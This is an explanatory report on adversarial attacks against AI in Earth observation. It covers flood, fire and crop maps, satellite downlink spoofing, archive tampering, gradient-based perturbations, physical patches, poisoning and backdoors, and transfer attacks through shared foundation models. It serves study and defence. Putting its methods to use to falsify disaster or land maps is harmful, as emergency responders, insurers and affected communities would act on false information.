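# Adversarial attacks on AI in environmental monitoring, crisis management and agriculture

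## How images of the Earth become decisions, and how inputs can be attacked

Remote sensing is the measurement of the Earth's surface or atmosphere from a distance, usually from satellites, aircraft or drones. It produces more data than people could look through. The European radar mission Sentinel-1 alone produces up to 6 terabytes a day, according to *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service* (Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues, 2026). So software does most of the analysis, turning the measurements into weather forecasts and maps of floods, fires, crops and land use. Emergency managers, public agencies and insurers act on the results.

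An adversarial attack on such a system deliberately manipulates the data that the software receives, or the data it learned from, to make it err. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to mislead neural networks, and the field grew from there. How much such attacks matter for a flood map depends on who can access the data, and at what point.

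### Sensors and tasks

An optical camera in orbit records reflected sunlight, so cloud blocks its view. A multispectral image has several wavelength bands, including some the eye cannot see. The infrared bands are useful for detecting fires, and NASA's alert service FIRMS locates them partly from infrared readings by the Terra and Aqua satellites. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own microwaves and records the echoes. Flood mappers rely on it because it works at night and through cloud. Weather forecasters combine satellite data with readings from stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. Some of those satellites are polar-orbiting and pass over a place at set times, while geostationary ones stay above the same place and observe it all day.

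The software's tasks differ mainly in their output. Scene classification gives a whole image one label, such as "airport". Object detection marks where particular things are, and semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as water or wheat, to every pixel. Change detection compares images of one place at two dates. Forecasting predicts rain, wind or temperature. Neural networks now do all of these tasks. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, a survey by Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), gives examples ranging from wildfire detection to weather forecasts from geostationary satellite images.

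In disaster response, the Global Flood Monitoring service, part of the EU's Copernicus programme, labels pixels as flooded or not. Land-use mapping works the same way but with more classes. The Copernicus Global Land Cover dataset sorts the world's land into 23 classes at a ground sampling distance (the width on the ground that one pixel covers) of 100 metres. The flood service lays its maps over that dataset to estimate how much farmland is under water. In crop monitoring, the classes are crops, and the images usually come from multispectral satellites such as the American Landsat series. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) lists agriculture among Landsat's uses.

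### One flood image, from the river to the map

Wagner and colleagues illustrate the flood service with a Sentinel-1 image of the Rhine near Wesel, taken on 17 July 2021 during the disastrous floods in Germany and the Benelux countries. The service only began operating at the end of that year, so its map of that day was made later. The steps below follow version 3.2.0, from November 2024. Version 4.0 updated the algorithms, according to the Expert Flood Monitoring Alliance's *Product Definition Document* (2025).

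Smooth water reflects radar pulses away from the sensor, so a flooded field looks dark in the image. Sand, tarmac, frozen soil and wet snow can look dark too, and wind that roughens the water makes it bright again. Anyone who controls a piece of land could therefore change how it appears in the radar image without touching a computer. The obstacle is the area they would have to alter, since each pixel of the flood map covers 20 by 20 metres and a square kilometre contains 2,500 of them.

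A transmitter on the ground can disturb the faint radar echoes that reach a satellite's sensor. In the trade article *How Earth Observation Companies Stay Ahead of the Cyber Threat* (Waterman, 2023), the head of the radar company Capella Space said the firm had seen interference with its imaging data, and industry sources placed such interference over conflict zones. Spoiling an image is much easier than adding a believable flood to it. To alter data inside the satellite, an attacker would need access to its software, for instance through a supplier. *Silent Subversion* (2026) demonstrated this with a rogue application that suppressed the star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it points, and sent false readings instead. The operator's screen showed normal packets with valid headers and timestamps. The experiment altered telemetry but not images.

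The next point of attack is the downlink, the radio link from the satellite to a ground station. The attacker needs a transmitter near the station, or a well-aimed antenna, with a signal strong enough to drown out the satellite's. Encryption or authentication would stop a forged signal, but Salkield and colleagues list more than a dozen satellites and satellite series without effective protection, including Terra, Aqua, Landsat and several weather satellites. One reason is age, since nobody can refit a satellite in orbit. Another is openness, as NASA leaves the Terra and Aqua link unencrypted so that scientists can run their own receivers. Salkield and colleagues also analysed FIRMS and found that an attacker could add fires to the dataset or remove them. They did not test a particular transmitter set-up, so how difficult the attack would be in practice remains an open question. Sentinel-1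 is not on their list, but the list is only a sample, so this does not show whether Sentinel-1 is protected.

The image goes from the ground station through processing at the European Space Agency (ESA) and into the Copernicus archive. The flood service checks that archive every ten minutes, downloads new images and corrects them for geometry and signal strength, which takes less than 45 minutes in all. Only an insider or someone who breaks into the system could alter a file at this stage, and NIST classes attacks on the platform as traditional cybersecurity. ESA offers digitally signed records that let users detect whether a Copernicus product has changed since signing. These records don't reveal earlier tampering, so a false image from a forged radio signal would still get a valid record.

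Old data deserve as much attention as new data. One of the service's three algorithms compares each image with the previous one from the same orbit, and another compares it with a model of what each pixel normally looks like on that day of the year. Monthly reference maps then mark where water is normal, and the service deletes any detected flood inside those areas. Someone who could edit the reference maps could therefore hide a flood without altering the image. Wagner and colleagues describe only the unintentional version of this problem, in which outdated reference maps cause errors in the flood product.

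The three algorithms vote, and normally a pixel counts as flooded when at least two of them agree. They use thresholds, rules for growing regions and Bayesian statistics rather than neural networks, so results from attacks on neural networks do not carry over to them directly. Xu and colleagues report that an older type of classifier, the support vector machine, suffers less from inputs designed against neural networks, though they warn that this does not make it robust. Voting helps when one algorithm has a weakness the others lack, but it helps much less against false data because all three use the same image. Other flood mappers do use machine learning. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has demonstrated one on part of the Colorado River basin in Texas, using the floods of July 2025.

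The finished map reaches users through websites and programming interfaces, normally within five hours of the satellite's pass and at best within 90 minutes. No analyst checks it first. To tamper with the map at this last step, an attacker would need access to the distribution server or the user's systems. Capella Space supplies a *Digital signature digest file* for its commercial radar images, which lists cryptographic fingerprints that buyers can use to check the files. This check works as long as the attacker cannot replace the list along with the image.

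The Copernicus Emergency Management Service's *global flood monitoring annual product and service quality assessment report 2023* (2024) gives an example of how a map informs a decision. The automatic flood map helps authorities choose the area for which they request detailed mapping by human experts. An error in the automatic map can therefore change which area the experts examine, unless reports from the ground correct it.

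### The adversarial example, defined

Most research on attacks starts at the model and takes access for granted. Let x be the input, a list of d numbers for an image with d pixel values, and let f(x) be the model's output. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ that satisfies two conditions:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The perturbation δ is the alteration, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the experiment allows. The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the alteration in a way that depends on p. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.04, no value may change by more than 0.04. With p = 2 it is the straight-line length of the whole alteration, and with p = 0 it is the number of values changed, regardless of how much. Researchers usually keep ε small enough that a person would not notice the alteration.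 A budget quoted for photographs is a poor guide for radar data, which have different units and noise.

The definition fits classification best. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an experimenter has to specify how many labels must change, or which ones. The definition fits forecasts even less well, because almost any change to the input slightly changes a predicted temperature. The condition f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) is then trivially true, so the experimenter has to set a minimum error that matters.

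Finding δ by trial and error would be hopeless for a large image, and attackers with access to the model use its gradient instead. During training, a program measures the model's error with a loss function ℒ and adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss smaller. A gradient-based attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss larger. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. The method known as projected gradient descent repeats one step:

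δᵢ₊₁ = Proj(δᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℒ(f(x + δᵢ), y)))

Here y is the correct label and α the step size. Each step moves every value a little up or down, depending on the sign of its gradient, and Proj trims the result back inside the budget. An older variant, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Xu and colleagues show an aerial image that the neural network AlexNet labels "airplane" but, after a slight perturbation, labels "runway" with high confidence. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that fool the model. It doesn't account for how the attacker would get the altered input into the chain.

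### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which manipulate the input to a finished model. A poisoning attack corrupts the data or labels from which a model learns, so the model is compromised before it receives its first real image. One form is the backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err when a chosen trigger appears and behave normally otherwise. Backdoors are demanding because, according to NIST, the attacker must control both some training data and the later input that carries the trigger. Poisoning can also target a safeguard. *SATversary* (2025) studies ground stations that recognise a satellite by the radio fingerprint of its transmitter, and describes how an attacker who altered the stored data could get a false transmitter accepted.

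Apart from what they control, attackers differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, which gradient methods require. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and has to use the model's answers to queries or a substitute model. According to NIST, recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. To use a substitute, the attacker trains a similar model, finds an input that fools it and hopes the same input fools the target. This relies on transferability, the tendency of inputs made to fool one model to fool others.

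*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) argues that white-box attacks are often not feasible because the details of deployed models are rarely fully disclosed. This is only partly true of public services. The flood service's algorithms are openly documented because emergency managers need to judge its maps, so an attacker could rebuild much of it. But the service takes images only from the Copernicus archive, so an outsider cannot submit trial images and observe the results. For a service designed this way, rehearsing an attack on a copy seems more plausible.

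An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The two are equivalent for a single pixel that is either flooded or dry, but they differ for a whole map, where scattering errors at random is much easier than making one village look dry while keeping the river around it believable. Targeted attacks also tend to transfer poorly between models. Xu and colleagues called this an open problem in 2022, and *GeoThreat* (2026) addresses it for vision-language models, which answer questions about satellite images in words.

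### Four ways for a flooded village to go missing

If a flood map shows a submerged village as dry, someone may have altered the model's input between the sensor and the software. In an adversarial attack in the strict sense, the alteration is small and causes the model to misclassify a nearly correct image. Forged downlink data are also an attack on the input, but they work differently. If an attacker sends false infrared readings, the fire-detection software processes them correctly and reports a fire that does not exist. This attack doesn't rely on small changes to real data, so hardening the model against small perturbations would not prevent it.

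An attacker can also change the scene itself, by covering, painting or rearranging what the sensor sees. Such an attack has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light, and in satellite images also despite changes between passes. Some papers blur the distinction between altering the scene and altering the image. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) fools classifiers with fog of natural-looking shape, but the fog is added by computer to the image file. It would count as a change to the scene only if someone produced such fog over a real landscape.

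A third possibility is that the official map was right but people believed something else. A fabricated picture of dry streets, or of a flood that never happened, is meant to deceive people directly, so it need not fool a model or pass through the processing chain. Signed satellite products do not protect someone who sees such a picture on a phone. Documented cases of deception therefore have to be sorted by whether they targeted people or the processing chain.

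The most likely explanation for a missing village is an ordinary error rather than an attack. Wagner and colleagues checked 104 floods from 2022 to 2024, when only one Sentinel-1 satellite was working. The service detected 73 and missed 21, most likely because the satellite passed at the wrong time or because more than one algorithm failed. There was no image of the other 10. The maps themselves were also only modestly accurate. In their worldwide check of an earlier version, the pixels that both the service and human interpreters marked as flooded made up 43.7% of those that either had marked, against a target of 70%. The share was even lower in hot deserts, where sand resembles water. Errors in the human reference data may explain some of the shortfall. Even so, with error rates like these, a missing village is weak evidence of sabotage, and one that an attacker did remove could easily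 be mistaken for an ordinary error.

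## Why theory predicts that these uses are exposed

A change too small for a person to notice can alter a model's answer. The best-known explanation starts from simple arithmetic, and it applies well to satellite images because they contain so many numbers.

### Many small changes add up

Take a model that multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The score is w·x, where x is the list of d input values and w the list of d weights. Suppose the model labels a patch of land "flooded" when the score is above zero and "dry" when it is below. An attacker who wants a higher score, and may change each value by at most ε, should raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one. All the changes then push the same way, and the total shift is

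ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation on this sum. The limit ε applies to each value separately, so an attacker can reach a larger sum in an image with more values without making any single change easier to see.

A patch of 64 by 64 pixels with the 13 bands recorded by the European optical mission Sentinel-2 contains 53,248 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The aligned perturbation then moves the score by 0.01 × 0.001 × 53,248, or about 0.53. Noise that moves each value by the same 0.01, but up or down at random, mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by 0.01 × 0.001 × √53,248, or about 0.002. The aligned perturbation has about 230 times the effect, although it changes each value by the same amount. A model can therefore cope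 well with sensor noise and still fail under attack.

A shift of 0.53 changes the classification only if the score starts close enough to zero. A patch with a score of −0.2 would be classified as flooded instead of dry, but one with a score of −3 would still be classified as dry. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states more generally that a small perturbation can be enough when the score is small compared with the size of the weights. The perturbation must also leave the true class unchanged, which is easier when the weights don't match the features that separate water from land.

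Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when ε was 0.25. That is a large perturbation, but people could still read the digits.

### From a weighted sum to a deep network

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that when the input changes only slightly, deep networks behave almost as if they computed a single weighted sum, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. They altered digits with a single gradient step, and a deep network misclassified 89.4% of them. The result supports their argument but doesn't show that the weakness is inevitable. A deep network can in principle represent a function that resists such changes, though ordinary training doesn't require it to.

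The worked example also exaggerates the effect of adding inputs, because it keeps every weight at 0.001 however many there are. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, typically about 1/√d in size, so the worst shift grows with √d rather than d. For the patch above, that gives a shift of 2.3 with 13 bands and 1.1 with three. The ten extra bands roughly double the shift, whereas fixed weights would more than quadruple it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d rule for many kinds of network before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, but it weakened and then vanished as they penalised steep gradients more heavily.

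Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They reduced the same pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks on them. They measured the mean squared change per value that an attacker needed to fool a network on 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each size, that figure was between about 6 and more than 20 times lower at the largest size than at the smallest. The √d rule predicts a factor of 39. Among undefended networks, the factor ranged from about 6 to more than 130 on the food and AI-generated images. Larger images were clearly easier to attack, but the rule predicts the size of the effect only roughly. None of the pictures came from a satellite, and an extra infrared band adds a new measurement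 instead of recording an existing one in finer detail.

The study also compared attacks that aimed for any wrong label with attacks that aimed for a chosen one. The second kind always required more distortion, but the difference was smaller for larger images. It is therefore risky to rely on precise errors being hard to produce. However, the attackers in this test knew the model completely and had to change only one label per image rather than part of a map.

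Some theorists argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier with enough inputs. Their proofs assume that the images of a class spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny part of that space, which makes one of the main proofs useless in practice. For 32-by-32 pictures of seeds, that proof would guarantee an adversarial example only if the attacker could change each pixel value by about half its full range. Real attacks succeed with much smaller changes, so the proof does not explain them.

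Researchers have not agreed on why models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020). Tanay and Griffin challenged the linear account in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), and the survey credits them with showing that some linear models are not sensitive to such attacks. They attribute the vulnerability to a decision boundary that runs close to the data at a slant. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes another account, in which models learn patterns that help to tell classes apart but that small changes can reverse. An agency could protect a crop map by using fewer bands if the number of inputs were the whole cause, but it has to change what the model learns if fragile patterns are to blame.

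### Late checks and unseen bands

Environmental monitoring is unusual in how little ground truth it has. Field measurements are expensive, delayed and unevenly spread, according to *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (Imtiaz, Nasr Azadani and Alamdari, 2026). A model trained with few labels is more likely to learn patterns that fit its training samples only by chance. Xu and colleagues consider adversarial attacks a more serious threat for hyperspectral images because training data are limited and the images' many narrow bands give the model so many inputs.

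A false result can also do more harm when ground truth arrives late. A rain forecast can be checked within days, but a wrong crop label may stand until someone visits the field. Imtiaz and colleagues describe a model that forecasts levels of microcystin, a toxin from algal blooms, in Lake Erie. Satellites cannot observe the toxin directly, so the model infers it from the colour of the water. Its forecasts explained about 62% of the variation in toxin levels eight days ahead, which is useful for planning, but an altered forecast could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error.

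Large changes to bands outside the visible range could go unnoticed, because a screen shows only three bands at a time. Someone who checks a 13-band image in natural colour doesn't see the other ten. *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (2023) compared models that used visible colour, near-infrared or both. The models that used both were the most accurate and coped better with natural disturbances than colour-only models, but they were also the least resistant to attack. Because the attack poisoned the training data, the experiment does not show that an extra band helps someone who alters the input to a trained model.

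How much a model depends on a band that people can't see, such as near-infrared, can't be judged from its accuracy. In *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (2023), classifiers with nearly the same accuracy relied on near-infrared to very different degrees because they combined the bands at different stages. An agency that buys a model based on its test score therefore doesn't know how an attack on one band would affect it.

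### One model behind many maps

Open archives let outsiders train a substitute model on the same kind of images that an agency uses, and open models save them some of that work. A geospatial foundation model is a large model pretrained on Earth-observation data and adapted to many tasks. One example is Prithvi, from NASA and IBM. *Clustering Guided Domain-Specific Pretrained Foundation Model for Very High-Resolution Arctic Remote Sensing* (2026) describes its later version, Prithvi-EO-2.0, as openly available and pretrained on 4.2 million samples. An agency typically adds a small part of its own for its task, but an attacker who has never seen that part can still study the pretrained model beneath it.

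An attacker may be able to mislead an AI system using only the part of its model that it shares with other systems. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked this part of several public models in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. The shared part turns an image into a list of features, which a task-specific part then converts into a label or a map. Their method changes the image in small steps to move its features as far as possible from the original ones. One altered image misled both a classifier and a segmentation model built on the same shared part, whereas attacks designed for one task worked poorly on another. The experiments used ordinary photographs, so they are a reason to test geospatial models but not evidence that those models fail.

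Further training doesn't necessarily remove an inherited weakness. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) attacked the base of SAM, a general model for outlining objects in images. The attack also worked on models derived from SAM whose developers had retrained all the parameters of that base. A more robust base may likewise make the models derived from it more robust.

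Shared models matter most when people treat two maps as independent evidence. Suppose each of two maps has a 10% chance of missing a particular flood. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If they fail for the same reason, both can miss it up to 10% of the time, and at that limit the second map adds no evidence. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that Prithvi has been used both to detect floods and to map fire scars. A backdoor in this shared base model could affect both uses, whereas an altered flood image would not affect a fire map made from a different image.

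The same paper, which does not discuss attacks, reports that pretraining raised Prithvi's score for flood detection only from 80.67% to 81.26%, measured by the overlap between the predicted and the true area. For fire scars the gain was 1.36 percentage points. If these figures are typical, an agency could train a separate model for its second map and lose very little accuracy. No single model has become the market standard either, and Imtiaz and colleagues cite benchmarks in which none is best at every task.

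### Who gains from a wrong map

A technical weakness matters more when someone has a reason to exploit it. Imtiaz and colleagues note that many uses of Earth observation allocate scarce resources, such as emergency response, inspections and restoration funds. Some people would benefit from an error in each of these allocations. Someone who has cleared forest illegally wants a false negative, where the map misses the clearing. Someone whose insurance pays out when a vegetation index falls below a set level wants a false positive for drought. A saboteur may be satisfied with any kind of error.

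An attack makes financial sense when

p · G > C + q · L

Here G is the gain if the attack works, p the chance that it works, C its cost, q the chance of getting caught and L the penalty. Automatic decisions raise p, because no official has to believe the map. Frequent ordinary errors lower q, because an attack can pass for one of them. With a fixed threshold, the owner of a field just above the payout limit needs only a small change in its score to get paid, and gains more from that change than other owners would.

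The inequality also explains why attacks might stay rare even where the stakes are high. A landowner can compare the cost of fooling a model with the cost of forging paperwork or bribing an inspector, which require no knowledge of machine learning. The people with the strongest local motive often lack the skill or access to attack a model, while a state that has both may prefer to use them elsewhere.

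In a disaster, officials have to act quickly, sometimes on maps that no analyst has checked. A false map may need to go undetected only until rescue boats have left. But in an inhabited area, phone calls, river gauges and people on the spot can expose a false map within hours. The danger from haste should be greatest where the map is almost the only information, as in a remote valley after its phone network has failed.

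### Fooling the model at every pass

In the worked example at the start of this section, the attacker controls every value in the image. If the data chain is well guarded, an outsider may be able to alter only the scene on the ground. If that person controls 1% of the pixels in the example, changes of 0.01 move the score by about 0.005 instead of 0.53. Repainting the same pixels so that every value changes by 0.5 would be visible, but it would move the score by about 0.27. However, an attacker using ordinary paint could not choose the value in each of the 13 bands independently, because each material reflects them in a fixed pattern.

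A pattern on the ground also has to work more than once, because the attacker usually can't replace it before each satellite pass. A satellite returns every few days, and by then the sun, the haze and the vegetation may all have changed. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018), the first study of adversarial examples for satellite images in visible light, centers on such repeated observations of one place.

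Researchers on self-driving cars had already argued about a similar problem. One group concluded that adversarial patterns posed no practical threat because many stopped working from a new viewpoint. Others then designed patterns for a whole range of viewpoints at once. Czaja and colleagues adapted that idea to satellites by choosing a single patch r that minimises

Σᵢ J(tᵢ(xᵢ) ⊕ tᵢ(r), ℓ) + penalty

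In this formula, xᵢ is the scene at pass i, tᵢ describes how the sensor records it, and ⊕ means laying the patch over the image. J is the model's loss for ℓ, the label the attacker wants. The penalty discourages patches that stand out from their surroundings. Regular orbits help the attacker predict when the satellite will pass and from what angle.

The test used 66 places with at least eight images each, all of which the model had classified correctly. Czaja and colleagues knew the model's internals and inserted square patches into the images digitally. They designed each patch using either the first image or the first four, then measured its success over the whole sequence of images.

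| Width of patch | Images used for design | Model gave the chosen label | Model gave any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

A patch designed on one image generalised poorly. In one sequence, it made the model classify a helipad as an office building, but the model recognised the helipad in a second, very similar image. Designing the patch on four images worked much better, though part of the improvement may be an artefact of scoring the whole sequence, including the images used for the design. In a sequence of eight, those made up half. The test also favoured the attacker because it excluded images with clouds, low sun or steep viewing angles.

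The protection that repeated passes give depends on how the system combines their results. At the best success rate, 53.1% per image, an attacker would have a 0.6% chance of getting the chosen label in all eight images if the passes were independent, and a 43% chance of getting it in most of them. Real passes share the same patch and model, so a patch that works once is more likely to work again, and the chance of eight successes should be higher than 0.6%. An alarm that goes off when a single image disagrees is still much harder to fool than a majority vote, but it would also raise more false alarms.

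Repeated passes protect a land-use map that draws on a year of images better than they protect a flood map, because a flood may last only a few days and there may be only one useful image of it. In change detection, a second image can even be a weakness, because the output depends on the difference between the two images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which altering only one of the two images disrupted the result.

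### Other sensors, processing and people

Adding a second type of sensor makes an attack harder. An object that looks like a crop to an optical camera may look nothing like one to radar, and Czaja and colleagues point out that a physical attacker would have to fool both sensors at once. Radar is not necessarily safer than optical imagery, since Xu and colleagues report experiments in which adversarial radar images transferred between models more readily than optical ones. A second sensor may also help less if the same model processes the data from both. The foundation model Clay, for example, accepts Sentinel-1 radar as well as Sentinel-2 and Landsat images, so two maps made from different sensors may still share its weaknesses.

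Coarse pixels make it harder to fool a model with a small object on the ground, because each pixel averages everything inside it and the object has little influence on the recorded value. Czaja and colleagues found that their patches worked less often when they covered fewer pixels. Coarse pixels don't hinder an attacker who can edit the image file.

Processing may weaken an attack before the model receives the image. Atmospheric correction removes the estimated effect of haze and gases, and resampling mixes neighbouring pixels, which could blur a finely tuned pattern. This helps only if the attacker alters the scene or the raw data, because changes to the finished product come after those steps. Processing also introduces faults. *RSPDBench* (Bin Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) tested foundation models on images with realistic product defects, such as misaligned bands and noise. Some combinations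 lowered performance by up to 38 percentage points more than their worst single defect did alone. The experiment did not involve an attacker, but it gives little reason to expect that ordinary processing makes models safer overall.

Human analysts have knowledge that the image doesn't contain. An analyst with an elevation map will question a flood map that shows a field under water and the lower field beside it dry, even if every pixel looks normal. But analysts may miss a change in an infrared band, and after a disaster they may have no time to look.

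## Computer experiments on land-use and crop maps

In most experiments on fooling land-use models, researchers alter image files on a computer and assume that an attacker could access them. These experiments show how badly a model can fail once an attacker controls its input. Changing a real landscape is a separate problem, and researchers try to imitate such changes with simulated fog and printed patches.

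### From single labels to whole maps

Research began with scene classification. Czaja and colleagues published a study in 2018, and Xu, Du and Zhang assessed targeted and untargeted attacks in 2020, according to *GeoThreat*. Chen and colleagues then found that ordinary white-box methods worked on both radar and optical images, according to *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*.

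In 2022, Yonghao Xu and Pedram Ghamisi published "universal adversarial examples" for black-box attacks. They mixed features from the middle layers of one model to make perturbations that also misled other models across more than one task, including segmentation. Bai and colleagues later designed a segmentation attack that affects only chosen classes. This would suit someone who wants to hide one land use, because a map full of errors is more likely to be checked.

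*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023; peer-reviewed version published October 2024) compared many standard models under the same conditions. The classification tests used AID, a set of 10,000 aerial images in 30 classes such as farmland, forest and airport. One attack that used full knowledge of each model reduced the accuracy of every classifier to below 0.05%.

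The benchmark also compared attacks with natural disturbances. The Swin-T network was the most robust to fog, rain and snow, but it was not among the five most robust models under a ten-step gradient attack. DenseNet-121 came third under that attack, yet it was outside the top five for every natural disturbance. These rankings don't show how far apart the models were, but they suggest that an agency can't judge a model's resistance to attack from a bad-weather test.

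Much of this evidence comes from a few researchers. Yonghao Xu co-authored the 2022 survey by Xu and colleagues, the work on universal examples, and the transfer-learning and change-detection studies described below. The benchmark and *GeoThreat* come from other groups, so the basic finding doesn't depend on one team. Independent teams still need to repeat the more detailed results.

### What a public pretrained model gives an attacker

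Labelled aerial images are scarce, so developers often start with a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and retrain only its last layer or last few layers. This is called transfer learning, and its uses include crop classification. In the transfer-learning study, the attacker knows which public model the developer started with but has never seen the finished classifier, its classes or its training images.

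The frozen layers turn an image into a list of numbers, the outputs of the model's neurons. ResNet-50, one of the models tested, produces 2,048 of them. In the simplest case, the retrained layer then computes a score for each class k:

sₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ + bₖ

Here φⱼ is the output of neuron j, wₖⱼ is its weight for class k, and bₖ is a constant. If φⱼ becomes abnormally large, the scores of classes with a large positive weight for it rise the most, and this one neuron can outweigh all the others. The attacker doesn't know the weights and so can't choose the resulting label, but can still make a wrong one likely.

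To raise the output of a neuron, the attack searches for a perturbation δ that minimises

average of (t − φ(x + δ))², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The average runs over ordinary photographs x, and t is an unusually high target value. The search uses the public model's gradient to find one δ that works across many photographs, which the experimenters added to aerial images. An attacker could therefore prepare the perturbation in advance and add it to each new image without further computation. A stronger version raises the outputs of 12 neurons at once, chosen because their outputs are closely related statistically.

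The budget was 16/255, about 6% of the range of pixel values. The tests used two image sets, AID and UCM. UCM has 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes, and each image covers an area only about 77 metres wide. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Public model used | UCM, unaltered | UCM, one neuron | UCM, 12 neurons | AID, unaltered | AID, one neuron | AID, 12 neurons |
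|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 | 18.3 | 11.5 | 89.7 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 20.9 | 14.4 | 90.4 | 10.9 | 6.8 |
| VGG-11 | 90.8 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 89.8 | 35.9 | 16.1 |
| VGG-19 | 91.3 | 28.4 | 16.8 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 |

Some classifiers did little better than random guessing, which would be right about 5% of the time on UCM and 3% on AID. They had learned to recognise aerial scenes, but their frozen layers still responded to a pattern computed from ordinary photographs.

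The attack still worked, but less well, when the attacker started with the wrong public model. The 12-neuron version then lowered accuracy by an average of 43 to 52 percentage points on UCM and 54 to 64 points on AID, depending on the model used to make the perturbation. The drop for individual combinations ranged from 21 to 71 points. However, the models were partly related, since ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have similar designs and all four models in the table were trained on the same photographs.

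The study did not test random noise of the same size, which matters because a change of 16/255 can lower accuracy by itself. In a preliminary experiment on ResNet-50, accuracy stayed at 86.5% when the perturbation was designed to produce the neuron's normal average output, but fell to 5.3% when it was designed to produce a very high one. This is some evidence that the size of the change alone did not cause the drop, but it is weaker than a noise test because the two perturbations may have differed in size.

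The victim models were also the easiest kind to attack through a public model. Retraining every layer might weaken the link between the public model and the finished classifier, but the study did not test how much. The result also does not apply directly to a model that uses all 13 Sentinel-2 bands, because a perturbation made from colour photographs has values for only three of them.

### Attacking a map of change

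Land-use authorities often care most about what has changed since the last image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, published in August 2026, tests models that mark which pixels changed between two dates and classify their land cover at each date. For example, a model might label a patch as cropland at the first date and as a building at the second.

The final map for each date shows the predicted land-cover class where the model predicts a change, and 0 everywhere else. A changed pixel is therefore correct only if the model detects the change and predicts the right class before and after it, and an attacker can target any of these three predictions.

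The experiments used four datasets and six models of three designs. Two datasets show cities. The third, JL1, shows cropland at 0.75 metres per pixel, and the fourth, LandsatSCD, shows dryland at 30 metres per pixel. All the images had three colour bands. The attacker knew the model and the correct labels, and could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, which is two levels in an image with 256 brightness levels.

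The study measured accuracy with an F-score from 0 to 100, which falls when a map misses real changes or reports false ones. A ten-step gradient attack on both images lowered the models' average scores from 61.5–76.0 to 8.0–11.3. Scores for locating change, regardless of class, fell much less, from 71–81 to 52–61. The altered maps still showed roughly where the land had changed but usually named the wrong classes, so an inspector who checked only the outlines might accept them.

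The outlines held up partly because this attack aimed at the final labels. When an attack aimed at the outlines instead, the score for locating change fell by 70% to 86%. An attack that combined several aims usually did less damage to the final map than one aimed directly at that map. A defender who tests only one part of the model could therefore miss a much more effective attack on another part.

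#### One date or both

An attacker who breaks into an archive might be able to alter an old image, while one who forges new data might be able to alter only the latest one. In the study, altering only the earlier image lowered the final score by 60% to 73%, depending on the model. Altering only the later image lowered it by 53% to 70%, and altering both lowered it by 85% to 90%. The attack on both images could change twice as many values, so its larger effect doesn't show that it was more efficient per value.

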